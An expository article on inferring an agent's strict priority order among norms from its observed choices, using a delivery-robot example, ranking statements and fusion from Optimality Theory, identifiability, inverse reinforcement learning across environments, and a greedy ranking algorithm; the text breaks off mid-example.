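# Learning a priority order among norms: what observed choices determine and how many are needed

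## What it means to learn a priority order among norms

A priority order among norms is a ranking that settles what an agent, whether a person, an institution or a machine, does when it cannot satisfy all of its norms at once. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, give the example of clinicians who allocate donor organs. They want the best match between organ and patient, but they also want to serve the people who have waited longest or whose need is most urgent, and these may be different people. Often nobody has written the ranking down, and sometimes a written ranking exists but people doubt whether the agent follows it. In both cases, an observer can learn something about which norm ranks higher by seeing which one the agent follows when two norms conflict.

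A norm, or rule, is a requirement that an option can satisfy or violate, possibly to a degree, and less violation is always better. An option's violation profile lists how much it violates each norm. A conflict is a choice between two options where at least one norm favours the first and at least one other favours the second. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, uses a narrower definition, in which two obligations conflict when both hold and no course of action fulfils both. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) adopts this narrower definition for robots. The wider definition also covers differences in degree, as when both options make a delivery late but one makes it later.

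### A delivery robot with four rules

For example, a robot might deliver parcels in a town under four rules. It must not endanger people (safety, S), it must obey traffic signals (T), it must deliver on time (punctuality, P) and it must make no noise at night (quiet, Q). The true order of these rules, from highest priority to lowest, is S, T, P, Q. An observer knows the rules but not which of the 24 possible orders is the true one.

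Late one evening the robot faces two choices, with these violation profiles:

| Option | S | T | P (minutes late) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: push through a crowd outside a cinema | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choice 1: go round by a cobbled lane | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Choice 2: take the cobbled lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Choice 2: take the smooth ring road | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

In the first choice, safety distinguishes the options, so the robot takes the detour by the lane. It would do so regardless of the noise, and even if the detour added two hours. In the second choice, nobody is in the way and neither route involves breaking a signal, so safety and traffic signals don't distinguish the options. Punctuality, the next norm in the order, then decides, and the robot takes the lane to arrive on time, although quiet favours the ring road.

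This is a strict priority order: the highest norm that distinguishes two options determines the choice, regardless of the lower norms. It is also called a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter on which they differ. Formally, if the norms are numbered from the top and vᵢ(x) is the degree to which option x violates norm i, the agent prefers x to y exactly when there is some i with vᵢ(x) < vᵢ(y), and vⱼ(x) = vⱼ(y) for every j < i. Hüyük and colleagues' definition is the same except that it uses rewards, where more is better. Two options can tie on a higher norm even if both violate it. If both routes in the second choice ran through the same red light, they would still tie on T, and P would still determine the choice.

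When there are more than two options, the priority order filters them one norm at a time. Linguists use ranked constraints on speech in the same way. Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, describes their usual procedure, which starts with the highest-ranked constraint, keeps only the candidates that violate it least, and repeats with the next constraint until one candidate is left.

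An observer can conclude from the first choice that S outranks both P and Q, since safety is the only rule that favours the lane. The second choice shows that P outranks Q. Each of these conclusions is a ranking statement. Neither choice involves traffic signals, so T could rank anywhere, and four of the 24 orders remain.

### The alternative: weights

An agent might instead give each norm i a positive weight wᵢ and choose the option x with the smallest sum of wᵢvᵢ(x) over all norms. Weights and ranks often lead to the same choices. If every norm is either kept or broken, the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 for S, T, P and Q give the same choices as the strict order, because each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights below it.

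If the weights are instead 10, 4, 3 and 2, the robot still waits at a red light when waiting only makes it late (3 against 4) or only means running a noisy fan under somebody's bedroom (2 against 4). But when waiting would make it both late and noisy, it runs the light, because 5 is more than 4. No ranking of the four rules produces this pattern, because running the light would require P or Q to rank above T, and the two simpler cases rule out both. Pater calls this a gang effect. It can arise only where violations trade off unevenly, for instance where breaking one rule avoids breaking two others. Where they trade off one for one, the robot follows the heavier norm just as it would follow the higher-ranked one, so an observer who sees only such cases cannot tell whether the norms are weighted or ranked.

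Weights and a strict priority order differ even more when violations come in degrees. If lateness counts by the minute and has no upper limit, no finite set of weights can reproduce the strict order, since enough minutes will outweigh a red light or an injured pedestrian. In linguistics, Prince and Smolensky's *Optimality* defines strict domination by the rule that success on a weaker constraint, however great, never makes up for failure on a stronger one, which makes numerical strengths unnecessary. *Constraint Conjunction versus Grounded Constraint Subhierarchies in Optimality Theory* notes that Smolensky himself later proposed an exception, in which two lower constraints together can overcome a higher one.

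Engineers sometimes approximate a ranking by giving the norms widely spaced weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with rules against injuring humans (weight 40,000), damaging the robot (200), and talking over people (5), and a duty to keep the rooms clean (1). For each time step in which the robot suspends a norm, it incurs a penalty equal to that norm's weight. Before any discounting of later steps, suspending the damage rule for 200 steps carries the same penalty as suspending the injury rule for one. The robot therefore behaves as if it had a strict order in short conflicts, but may not in long ones.

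### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Somebody who claims to have learned an agent's priorities may have done one of three rather different things.

The most demanding is to recover the order itself: to name S, T, P, Q and exclude the other 23 possibilities.

Predicting every choice that the order dictates is a weaker achievement than identifying the order, because several orders may dictate the same choices. Prince (2006), in *Implication & Impossibility in Grammatical Systems*, uses separate terms for the order and the choices. A formal grammar is a complete ranking of the constraints, while a grammatical system is the set of outputs that a ranking selects. There are n! rankings of n constraints (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but typically far fewer systems. Riggle, in *The Complexity of Ranking Hypotheses in Optimality Theory*, works with five constraints on syllables, such as bans on deleting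 a sound or ending a syllable in a consonant. Their 120 rankings yield only twelve distinct languages. A learner who has identified the right language will predict every form correctly but may not know which of several rankings the speaker has.

Part of the gap arises because a choice may not show how the rejected options rank against each other, while the full order does. Suppose the robot can arrive late, arrive on time by endangering a pedestrian, or arrive on time by running a red light. If it arrives late, S and T both outrank P, but we can't tell which of S and T ranks higher, or which of the rejected options the robot would take if arriving late became impossible. Prince concludes that an analyst should look for the ranking conditions that the data require rather than one complete ranking that fits, since many of the relations in a complete ranking are there only because the constraints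 had to be written in a line. That seems right for norms as well. A published list of ten principles in order implies 45 pairwise rankings, and the evidence may bear on only some of them.

The least demanding goal is to predict most choices in typical situations. Suppose that in two of every hundred cases S and T are indifferent while P and Q disagree. A learner who believes the order is S, T, Q, P has the last two norms reversed but still predicts 98 percent of the robot's choices. This may be enough for someone who wants a substitute for the robot on its ordinary rounds. It is much less reassuring to someone who wants to know what the robot will do in a rare emergency, or after a move to a town where night deliveries are common, because the 98 percent holds only for the mix of situations in which the learner measured it.

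### Whether data can settle the order, and how much data it takes

An order is identifiable if no other order would produce the same data, even with unlimited data of the kind available. If the robot works only by day, it never breaks Q, the rule about quiet at night, so Q could be in any of four positions in the order. All four remain possible however many daytime deliveries we observe, but observations from one suitable night could determine Q's position.

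Sometimes no amount of observation can reveal which of two norms ranks higher. Prince gives a case with two constraints and three candidates, which carries over to traffic rules. One rule forbids running any red light, and the other forbids running a red light at a school crossing. Suppose we count only whether the robot broke each rule on a given trip. A trip can then break neither rule, the general rule alone, or both. Under either order, a trip that breaks neither rule beats the other two kinds. A trip that breaks only the general rule also beats one that breaks both, because they tie on the general rule and the first does better on the school rule. Both orders therefore rank the trips the same way and predict the same choices.

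The result depends on how the rules measure violations. If they count lights instead, the robot might have to choose between running two ordinary red lights and running one at a school. The general rule favours running the one at the school, since that is one violation rather than two, while the school rule favours running the two ordinary lights. A single choice therefore shows which rule has priority.

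Identifiability concerns whether the data can ever settle the order. Sample complexity is the number of cases a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. Riggle uses the standard definition from computational learning theory, which fits the goal of predicting most choices. Under this definition, the learner forms a hypothesis from cases drawn at random from some source and must, with the stated confidence, misjudge less than a stated share of further cases from the same source.

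A sample complexity therefore means little unless we know whether the goal is to recover the order or to predict choices. With the two yes-or-no traffic rules, both orders give the same answers, so no number of observations can reveal the order, but a learner can predict every choice without observing any.

### Where the theory comes from

Four lines of research have worked on versions of this problem, for the most part with different purposes.

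In psychology, the best-known strict order is the take-the-best heuristic, which Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996 as a model of quick human judgment. *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies* (Schmitt and Martignon, 2006) explains it with the original task of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The judge has nine yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city is a state capital or has a football team in the national league. The heuristic goes through the cues in order and stops at the first one on which the cities differ. It ranks cues by validity, the share of correct answers among the pairs that a cue distinguishes. In a small example with Hamburg, Essen and Düsseldorf, the football cue distinguishes two pairs and is right both times (validity 1), while the state-capital cue distinguishes two and is right once (validity 1/2). The aim here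 is to find an order that predicts a fact about the world, whereas someone studying the delivery robot wants to find the order that the robot already has, but the mathematics of learning from compared pairs applies to both.

Lexicographic preference learning, a branch of machine learning, comes closer. According to Hüyük and colleagues, most of its methods start from a known but unordered set of attributes and infer the order in which a decision-maker compares them. Some methods learn trees instead of lists, so the order of the lower attributes can depend on the outcome on the higher ones. Hüyük and colleagues infer the attributes as well as their order. They also let the decision-maker ignore differences below some threshold. Under the strict definition, a delay of one second would override every lower rule.

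Linguists have studied the problem most closely, within Optimality Theory, which Prince and Smolensky first presented in 1991. The theory holds that all languages share the same constraints and differ only in how they rank them. English speakers say "it rains" because the constraint that every sentence needs a subject outranks the one against meaningless words. Italian has the opposite ranking, so its speakers say "piove" ("rains"). On this theory, a child learning a language must work out the ranking of known constraints from examples of what speakers say, which is almost exactly the task of the robot's observer.

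The last line of work comes from robotics. Kasenberg and Scheutz wrote norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "at every future time step", so that a robot could check a whole course of behaviour against them. In a follow-up, they took the norms as given and inferred the weights that best fit observed behaviour. Scheutz and Little report in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that these methods came with formal guarantees but were feasible only in small domains.

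### Four working assumptions

The basic theory takes for granted that a strict order governs the choices, and it adds four assumptions about the observer and the data.

The problem assumes that the observer knows the norms, which is a real restriction. A separate literature drops this assumption. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020), a newcomer to a society infers another agent's goal, generates the other plans that would have reached it, and treats whatever the agents consistently avoid as a possible prohibition.

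The observer must also know how far each option violates each norm. Suppose the ring road in the second choice passes a hospital entrance where the robot might hit somebody, and the observer overlooks this. The observer will conclude that the robot chose the lane because it ranks punctuality above quiet, when it actually chose the lane for safety.

All the choices come from one agent with one priority order. If a log contains choices from two robots with different orders, the robots may choose differently when given the same options, and the observer may find that no single order fits all the choices.

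Finally, we assume the agent makes no errors. A single error can put a low-priority norm above a high-priority one in the learned order, and a strict order cannot treat that error as a small deviation. Oren and Meneguzzi had a similar problem and had to extend their basic method because it could not learn when agents sometimes broke the norms.

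## Turning observed choices into statements about the order

An agent with a priority order can choose by filtering its options one norm at a time, but an observer has to work backwards from the chosen option to the orders that could have led to it. Brasoveanu and Prince (2005), in *Ranking and Necessity Part I*, call this the ranking problem and start by breaking each choice into pairs. If the robot took one of six routes, the observer compares that route with each of the other five.

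### Comparing the chosen option with each rejected one

For each pair, the observer marks every norm W (for winner) if the chosen option violates it less, L (for loser) if the rejected option violates it less, and e if the two options violate it equally. Only the direction of the difference counts, so a one-minute difference in lateness gets the same mark as a one-hour difference. The ranking statement is that at least one W norm outranks every L norm. Prince's *Entailed Ranking Arguments* (2002) introduced such statements as elementary ranking conditions and worked out their logic.

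The e norms cannot separate the two options, so the highest norm in the true order with a W or an L decides between them. The robot took the chosen option, so this norm must have a W, and every L norm must be below it. Conversely, any order with a W norm above all the L norms would have led to the same decision between these two options. The statement therefore holds in exactly those orders that fit the comparison.

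Suppose the robot meets a red light on a night delivery. It can wait, which makes it 5 minutes late, or avoid the light by cutting across a crowded square. Beyond the light, it can take the cobbled lane, which is noisy, or the ring road, which is smooth but takes 12 minutes longer. The robot waits and then takes the lane.

| Route | S | T | P (minutes late) | Q (noisy streets) | Ranking statement |
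|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen:** wait, then lane | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | |
| Run the light, then lane | 0 e | 1 W | 0 L | 1 e | T outranks P |
| Wait, then ring road | 0 e | 0 e | 17 W | 0 L | P outranks Q |
| Run the light, then ring road | 0 e | 1 W | 12 W | 0 L | T or P outranks Q |
| Cut across the square | 1 W | 0 e | 0 L | 0 L | S outranks P and Q |
| Wait, take the lane, circle the block | 0 e | 0 e | 9 W | 1 e | none |

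Together these statements put T above P, P above Q, and S above P. Only two of the 24 orders remain: S, T, P, Q and T, S, P, Q. The robot found a route that satisfied both the safety norm and the traffic rules, so its choice doesn't show which of the two ranks higher.

### What different conflicts reveal

How much a comparison reveals depends on how many norms stand on each side. If w norms have a W and l norms have an L, the statement holds in a share w/(w + l) of all orders, because each of these norms is the highest of the group in equally many orders. With four rules, the possibilities include these:

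| Norms favouring the chosen option | Norms favouring the rejected option | Ranking statement | Orders left, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | T | S outranks T | 12 |
| S | T, P, Q | S outranks T, P and Q | 6 |
| S, T, P | Q | S, T or P outranks Q | 18 |
| S, T | P, Q | S outranks both P and Q, or T does | 12 |
| S, T | none | none | 24 |

When one norm conflicts with one other, the choice shows which of the two ranks higher. When a single norm prevails against several, the choice shows that it outranks each of them, which is the most useful evidence an observer can get from one comparison. When several norms favour the chosen option, the observer can't tell which of them was responsible. For example, if running a light would also endanger somebody, and the robot waits although it will be late, the observer learns only that S or T outranks P. A conflict of two norms against two leaves as many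 possible orders as a conflict of one against one, but it doesn't determine the ranking of any pair.

The observer cannot know in advance how informative a conflict will be, since that depends on which option the agent chooses. As Riggle points out, the opposite choice would turn every W into an L and every L into a W, and each order satisfies exactly one of the two resulting statements (unless the options tie on every norm). Suppose safety favours one option and the other three rules favour the other. If the robot protects people, the observer learns three pairs, with safety above each of the other rules, but if it doesn't, the observer learns only that at least one of those rules outranks safety.

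A choice that violates no norm gives no information about the order. A robot that drives carefully down an empty road with time to spare keeps all four rules, so even a thousand such trips would rule out none of the 24 possible orders.

The reverse case, a row with an L and no W, is more troubling because no order could have led to the choice. The chosen option is worse than an available alternative on some norm and better on none. Linguists call such an option harmonically bounded. Prince stresses that this depends on the alternatives, because an option that wins under some order can win under none once a better option joins the set. If the robot seems to have taken a harmonically bounded route, the observer may have overlooked a norm, measured a violation wrongly, or listed a route that was not available.

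A strict order can also rule out a compromise that no single alternative beats on every norm. Suppose the lane gets the robot there on time through four noisy streets, the ring road makes it 12 minutes late without noise, and a mixed route makes it 5 minutes late with one noisy street. A robot that ranks punctuality above quiet takes the lane, and one with the opposite ranking takes the ring road. A robot that counts each noisy street as three minutes of lateness takes the mixed route, which totals 8 minutes, while the other two total 12 each. An observer who assumes a strict order will conclude from the rejected lane that quiet outranks punctuality, and from the rejected ring road that punctuality outranks quiet.

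### Combining statements

Some statements follow from others. If S outranks both P and Q, then S outranks P, and if S outranks P, then S or T outranks P. The first step changes Q's mark from L to e, and the second changes T's mark from e to W. Brasoveanu and Prince report that every entailment from one informative statement to another consists of such steps. The observer can therefore test whether one entails another by checking that no norm's mark is lower in the second statement than in the first, where L is lowest and W is highest. In the robot's table, "P outranks Q" entails "T or P outranks Q", so the comparison with running the light and taking the ring road added nothing.

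Two or more statements can also have consequences that none of them has alone. Prince's fusion operation finds these by combining the marks for each norm:

- L if any of the statements has an L for that norm;
- e if all of them have an e;
- W otherwise.

With the norms listed as S, T, P, Q, "T outranks P" is (e, W, L, e) and "P outranks Q" is (e, e, W, L). Their fusion is (e, W, L, L), or "T outranks P and Q". So T outranks Q, although neither original statement compares them.

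Fusion works because, in any order that satisfies all the statements, one norm ranks highest among those marked W or L in at least one statement. That norm can't have an L anywhere, because an L would require another norm in the group to outrank it. Its fused mark is therefore W, and it outranks all the norms whose fused mark is L.

Riggle gives an example with four constraints in which no single statement settles a pair:

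| Statement | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 or C2 outranks C4 | W | W | e | L |
| C2 or C3 outranks C1 | L | W | W | e |
| C1 or C4 outranks C3 | W | e | L | W |
| **Fusion** | L | W | L | L |

The fused statement is that C2 outranks C1, C3 and C4. Each of those three has at least one L, so another constraint must rank above it, and only C2 can be at the top.

The observer still has to keep the original statements, because fusion can lose information. Six orders have C2 at the top, but two of them put C3 above both C1 and C4, which one of the original statements rules out. Only four orders fit all three statements. Sometimes the fused statement is even weaker than each of its parts, as when "S outranks Q" and "T outranks Q" fuse to "S or T outranks Q".

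Either-or statements can be enough to determine a complete order. Brasoveanu and Prince show this with an analysis of Swedish, in which four constraints determine whether consonants are voiced (like *d* and *g*) or voiceless (like *t* and *k*). If we number the constraints from the top, three of the comparisons show that 3 outranks 4, that 2 or 4 outranks 3, and that 1 or 3 outranks both 2 and 4. Since 3 outranks 4, 2 must outrank 3. Then 3 cannot outrank 2, so 1 must outrank both 2 and 4. The full order is therefore 1, 2, 3, 4, even though only one of the comparisons set a single constraint against another. An observer may likewise be able to learn the full order of a set of norms without seeing every pair conflict on its own.

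Fusion also exposes contradictions. Riggle's example has three statements: C1 or C3 outranks C2, C2 or C3 outranks C1, and C1 or C2 outranks C3. Any two are compatible, but all three fuse to (L, L, L), which is a contradiction because whichever constraint is at the top, one of the statements requires another constraint above it. An agent that counts violations could easily produce this pattern. If the robot will break any one of T, P and Q to avoid breaking the other two, three choices are enough to generate these statements, and no strict order fits them.

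A set of statements is contradictory exactly when some subset of it fuses to a row with at least one L and no W. Fusing only the whole set can miss a contradiction. For example, "T outranks P", "P outranks T" and "S outranks Q" together fuse to "S outranks T, P and Q", which has a W, but the first two alone fuse to a row with no W. Twenty statements have over a million subsets, so the algorithms that build an order from statements use a faster test for contradictions.

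### Behaviour over time

A delivery is a long series of actions, or trajectory, and many norms concern the whole of it, so Kasenberg and Scheutz write them in temporal logic. The rule that whenever the light is red, the robot stays stopped until it is green might be written G(red → (stopped U green)), where G means "at all times" and U means "until". In this setting, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do in every situation that may arise, and the rejected options are all the other policies it could have followed.

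The observer can't see those rejected policies and has to compute them from a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. For temporal norms, the state must also record relevant past events. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, simulated a care robot that should help a patient only if the patient's most recent signal gave consent. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward an agent is maximising, to the robot's behaviour. The algorithm's states included the current signal but not previous ones, and the policy it learned was wrong in 30 to 70 percent of time steps in each of 500 trials.

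Both papers solve this by translating each norm into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the trajectory step by step and stores only what the norm requires. Each state of the enlarged model combines a state of the environment with a state of the automaton. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could instead add the patient's last signal to the original states, but the designer would then have to know beforehand which facts the norm makes relevant. This is less of a problem for someone learning only a priority order, because that person already knows the norms.

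The observer also needs a measure of how far a trajectory violates each norm. Kasenberg and colleagues use the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. With this measure, the observer can mark whole trajectories W, L or e as before.

Comparing whole trajectories is important because single steps can be misleading. When the robot turns into the cobbled lane, it may not be late yet, so an observer who looks only at that moment sees it make noise for no benefit, which no order can explain. Over the whole trip, the ring road would have made the robot late, so the correct statement is that P outranks Q.

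One trajectory can yield many comparisons. A trip through ten junctions with two exits each has 1,024 possible routes, so choosing one rejects 1,023. With four norms, most of these comparisons are repeats, because only 81 different rows of marks are possible, and only 50 of those contain both a W and an L. Riggle uses the same fact in linguistics, where there may be infinitely many rejected candidates, but they can produce only finitely many different statements.

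This makes demonstrations efficient, at least at first. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared them with other kinds of feedback for learning rewards that are weighted sums of features. Five demonstrations narrowed down the possible weights more than five pairwise comparisons of trajectories, because each demonstration implies that its trajectory is at least as good as every feasible alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the least uncertainty, because they can also rank two inferior trajectories against each other, which a demonstration never does.

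The choice of alternatives matters just as much when the aim is to discover the norms. The method in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), which Kasenberg and colleagues also use, searches for short formulas that the agent violates much less than a policy of random actions would. Comparing the agent with random actions is a sensible way to find norms but would be a poor way to rank them. A robot that drove at random would run lights, hit people, arrive late and make noise, so every norm would get a W and the comparison would reveal nothing about their order.

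### When the observer is wrong about the alternatives

Suppose the observer of the night delivery believes that the robot could also have taken an underpass, which would have got it there on time but with two noisy streets. The chosen route was 5 minutes late with one noisy street. The comparison gives P an L and Q a W, so the observer concludes that quiet outranks punctuality. But the underpass was locked. The observer can detect the mistake because the comparison with the ring road gives the opposite statement. Without the ring road as an alternative, the observer would have had no warning.

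An agent may also be unaware of an option that is physically available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

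Freedman and colleagues then simulated people demonstrating paths through grids containing lava, and robots with wrong beliefs about which paths those people could have demonstrated. They measured how much worse each robot performed than one with correct beliefs. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but the mean loss was 2.059 when the robot wrongly believed the best path was available to the person and also overlooked some of the person's real options. The mean was 0.228 when the robot made only the first of these mistakes, and −0.001 when the person's real options and the options the robot believed they had both included the best path but otherwise differed.

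A few extreme cases account for most of that 2.059. In one illustration, the person had only two paths, both bad, and picked the slightly better one. The robot overlooked the other bad path and assumed several good ones were available, so the chosen path was the longest in the robot's set and went through the most lava. The robot inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth.

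Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume too many options than too few. For a strict order, this seems only partly right. If the observer adds an option the agent didn't have, the resulting statement is true if the agent would have rejected that option, but false if the agent would have preferred it, and a false statement may eliminate the true order. Leaving out a real option only loses a statement. The robots in their simulations treated people's choices as somewhat noisy, so no single comparison could rule anything out completely. An observer who treats each statement as certain has more reason to leave out doubtful options.

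### When outcomes depend on chance

An agent chooses a policy, but the trajectory also depends on luck. Suppose the cobbled lane is certain to be noisy and makes the robot late with probability 0.1, while the ring road is quiet and makes it late with probability 0.4. The robot takes the lane and arrives on time, but traffic is light that night, so it would have been on time by the ring road too. An observer who compares the actual outcome with what would have happened on the ring road finds an L for quiet and no W, as if the noise had gained the robot nothing. The observer should instead compare what the robot could expect from each route when it set out. Punctuality then gets a W, since 0.1 is less than 0.4, and the resulting statement is that P outranks Q.

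Chance also makes conflict harder to define. In the example, the robot can be both quiet and punctual if it takes the ring road and is lucky, so the obligations don't conflict in the narrow sense of deontic logic, but each route gives it a better chance of fulfilling a different one. Kasenberg and Scheutz also note that the highest achievable probability of satisfying every norm may be zero. All policies then tie on that measure, even if some break one minor norm and others break them all. This is why they measure how much each norm is violated instead of asking only whether the agent can satisfy them all.

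Comparing policies by their expected violations also makes it more important to know the agent's threshold for ignoring small differences, because almost any two policies differ slightly in risk. Suppose one route carries a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody and another carries a two-in-a-million chance. A robot might ignore the difference and take the riskier route to arrive on time. An observer who counted the difference would conclude that punctuality outranks safety.

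### Observing the agent in several environments

Even a perfect model of one environment may not determine the agent's priorities. Researchers have studied this most closely for rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the inference ill-posed because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in a standard model where the agent picks better actions more often but not always, behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to a potential, a quantity attached to each state. Roughly, one can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it when the agent leaves, and the agent will behave as before because the bonuses cancel out.

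A second environment can remove some of this ambiguity. Larian and colleagues proved that what an observer can learn in an environment depends on the differences between its feasible trajectories. If a second environment allows a new kind of difference, some wrong reward will fit all possible feedback from the first environment but not all possible feedback from the second.

Similarly, with a strict order, the observer may be able to learn the position of Q only in a town with night deliveries. The observer can also combine statements from two towns, provided the robot has the same order in both. If choices in one town show that T outranks P and choices in the other show that P outranks Q, then T outranks Q, even if T and Q never conflict in either town.

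The newest results concern which environments to use. Earlier work proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with an algorithm that repeatedly picks the environment expected to be most informative. In a test with 100 random mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that used 100 and went through the mazes in turn.

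Varied environments alone can provide much of the benefit. Villin and colleagues also trained learners on sets of ten environments and tested them on 1,000 new ones, measuring the worst loss in performance. When the ten were about equally different from one another, a learner that saw only one of them had a loss of 0.182. Going through all ten in turn reduced this to 0.032, and actively choosing among them reduced it only slightly further, to 0.029. Active choice mattered more when some of the ten were nearly redundant and others were unusual, with losses of 0.244 for one environment, 0.196 for all ten in turn and 0.126 for active choice.

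Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has one part that shrinks with the number of demonstrations and another that depends only on which situations the training environments leave out. More demonstrations from the same environments therefore cannot remove the second part.

One of their findings probably doesn't carry over to priority orders. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that it valued all the reachable squares equally. An observer who already knows the norms would get only e marks from this indifference and learn nothing about the norms' order.

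An observer may not need to recover the full reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ in a suitable way, the learned reward will transfer to new ones even when part of it remains unidentified. Similarly, an observer may be able to predict a robot's choices in a new town without knowing its complete priority order.

Larian and colleagues achieved transfer in practice with almost no loss in held-out environments by selecting environments that complemented one another. But their method needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it shows how informative a well-chosen set of environments can be, but not how easily an observer could find one.

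Language models still have trouble with a more basic step, learning a norm from what others do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put models into simulated communities, such as a café or a clothing shop, each with an arbitrary hidden rule. Breaking the rule was always physically possible but led to a visible penalty, so the models had to distinguish what the others could do from what they were allowed to do. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 percent of test episodes, and in 51.3 percent when the layout was new, so the change of layout made little difference. The main difficulty was finding the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0 percent of episodes on the familiar layout, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule.

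The models learned most from their own penalties, less from the penalties of others, and almost nothing from watching others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, and changed its mind only after it was penalized itself.

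## Finding the orders that the data leave open

Once an observer has turned an agent's choices into ranking statements, the orders that remain are those that satisfy every statement. Four norms have only 24 orders, so the observer can check them all, but ten norms have more than 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. But the observer can find one order that fits, or discover that none does, with very little work.

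### Building an order from the top

A greedy algorithm fills the order from the top down:

1. Find every norm that has no L in any statement on the list, and place these norms together on the highest free level.
2. Cross out every statement in which one of these norms has a W. That norm now outranks all of the statement's L norms, so the statement will hold whatever comes next.
3. Repeat with the norms and statements that are left. If every norm that is left has an L in some statement that is left, stop, because no order fits the data.

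For the robot's night delivery, the list was "T outranks P", "P outranks Q", "T or P outranks Q" and "S outranks P and Q". Only P and Q have an L, so S and T go on the top level. They explain every statement except "P outranks Q". In the next round P has no L, so it goes on the second level, and Q goes on the third. S and T can go in either order, which leaves the same two orders as before.

The resulting order always fits the data. The algorithm crosses out a statement only after placing one of that statement's W norms, and it places a norm only after crossing out every statement that gives the norm an L.

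The algorithm also never stops too early. Suppose some order fits all the statements, and take the highest norm in that order that has not yet been placed. If a remaining statement marked this norm L, the order would have to rank one of that statement's W norms above it. The algorithm would already have placed that W norm and crossed out the statement. So no remaining statement marks the norm L, and the algorithm can place it.

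When no order fits, the norms and statements left over help to locate the contradiction. Given "T outranks P", "P outranks T" and "S outranks Q", the algorithm places S and then Q, but it can place neither T nor P, so these norms and the two statements about them are left over. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, prove that the leftovers are the same whichever norm one places first when several are available. However, the leftovers can include statements that play no part in the contradiction. If the observer had also recorded "P outranks Q", for example, that statement would be left over too.

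Two fields arrived at this algorithm. Linguists know it as Recursive Constraint Demotion, which Bruce Tesar and Paul Smolensky developed in the 1990s for learning constraint rankings. In research on preferences, *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues) credits a 2007 paper by Dombi and colleagues with a greedy algorithm that does the same for lexicographic orders, and extends it to conditional priorities. For example, a shopper may care more about colour than about the disc drive when buying a laptop, but less when buying a desktop computer. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (Wilson and George, 2024) identifies a property that lets a greedy algorithm check many natural kinds of preference statement for consistency.

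Eisner (2000), in *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, points out that if every statement has a single W norm, the algorithm reduces to topological sorting, the standard way to schedule tasks when some must come before others. He uses a bookkeeping technique from topological sorting to make the running time grow only with the number of marks. Twenty statements about four norms contain at most 80 marks, so this is far faster than fusing every subset.

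Listing the statements can be the harder part, because one choice may reject an enormous number of options. Eisner avoids the list by working with the options directly. At each step, he looks for a constraint that, in every observed choice, the chosen option violates no more than any remaining option does. He places that constraint next in the order and discards the options that violate it more than the chosen one does.

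On the night delivery, this method places S and T first and discards the routes that run the light or cut across the square. Of the three routes left, the chosen one is the least late, so P comes next. At every step, the method must find the best options under a partly built order, which for a robot means solving a planning problem. Eisner proves that, unless P = NP, no method is fast in every case even for checking a given ranking against all the alternatives.

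### One answer among many

The greedy algorithm returns an order that fits the observed choices, but it may not be the agent's order. The robot's first two choices showed that S outranks P and Q, and that P outranks Q. Neither choice involved traffic signals, so T has no L, and the algorithm puts it on the top level with S. The output therefore ranks traffic signals above punctuality and quiet, but a robot that ranks traffic signals last would have made the same two choices.

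Reordering the norms within each level can miss some of the orders that fit the data. It gave all of them for the night delivery, but here it gives only two of the four, those that start with S, T or T, S. The other two are S, P, T, Q and S, P, Q, T.

*Erc Sets and Antimatroids* (Merchant and Riggle, 2012) works through a case with four constraints and two statements, which carries over to the robot. Suppose the robot sounds its horn at night to warn a cyclist, so S outranks Q. Later it waits at a red light, which makes it late and keeps its noisy fan running under somebody's window. Driving through the light would have endangered a pedestrian, so this choice shows only that at least one of S and T outranks both P and Q.

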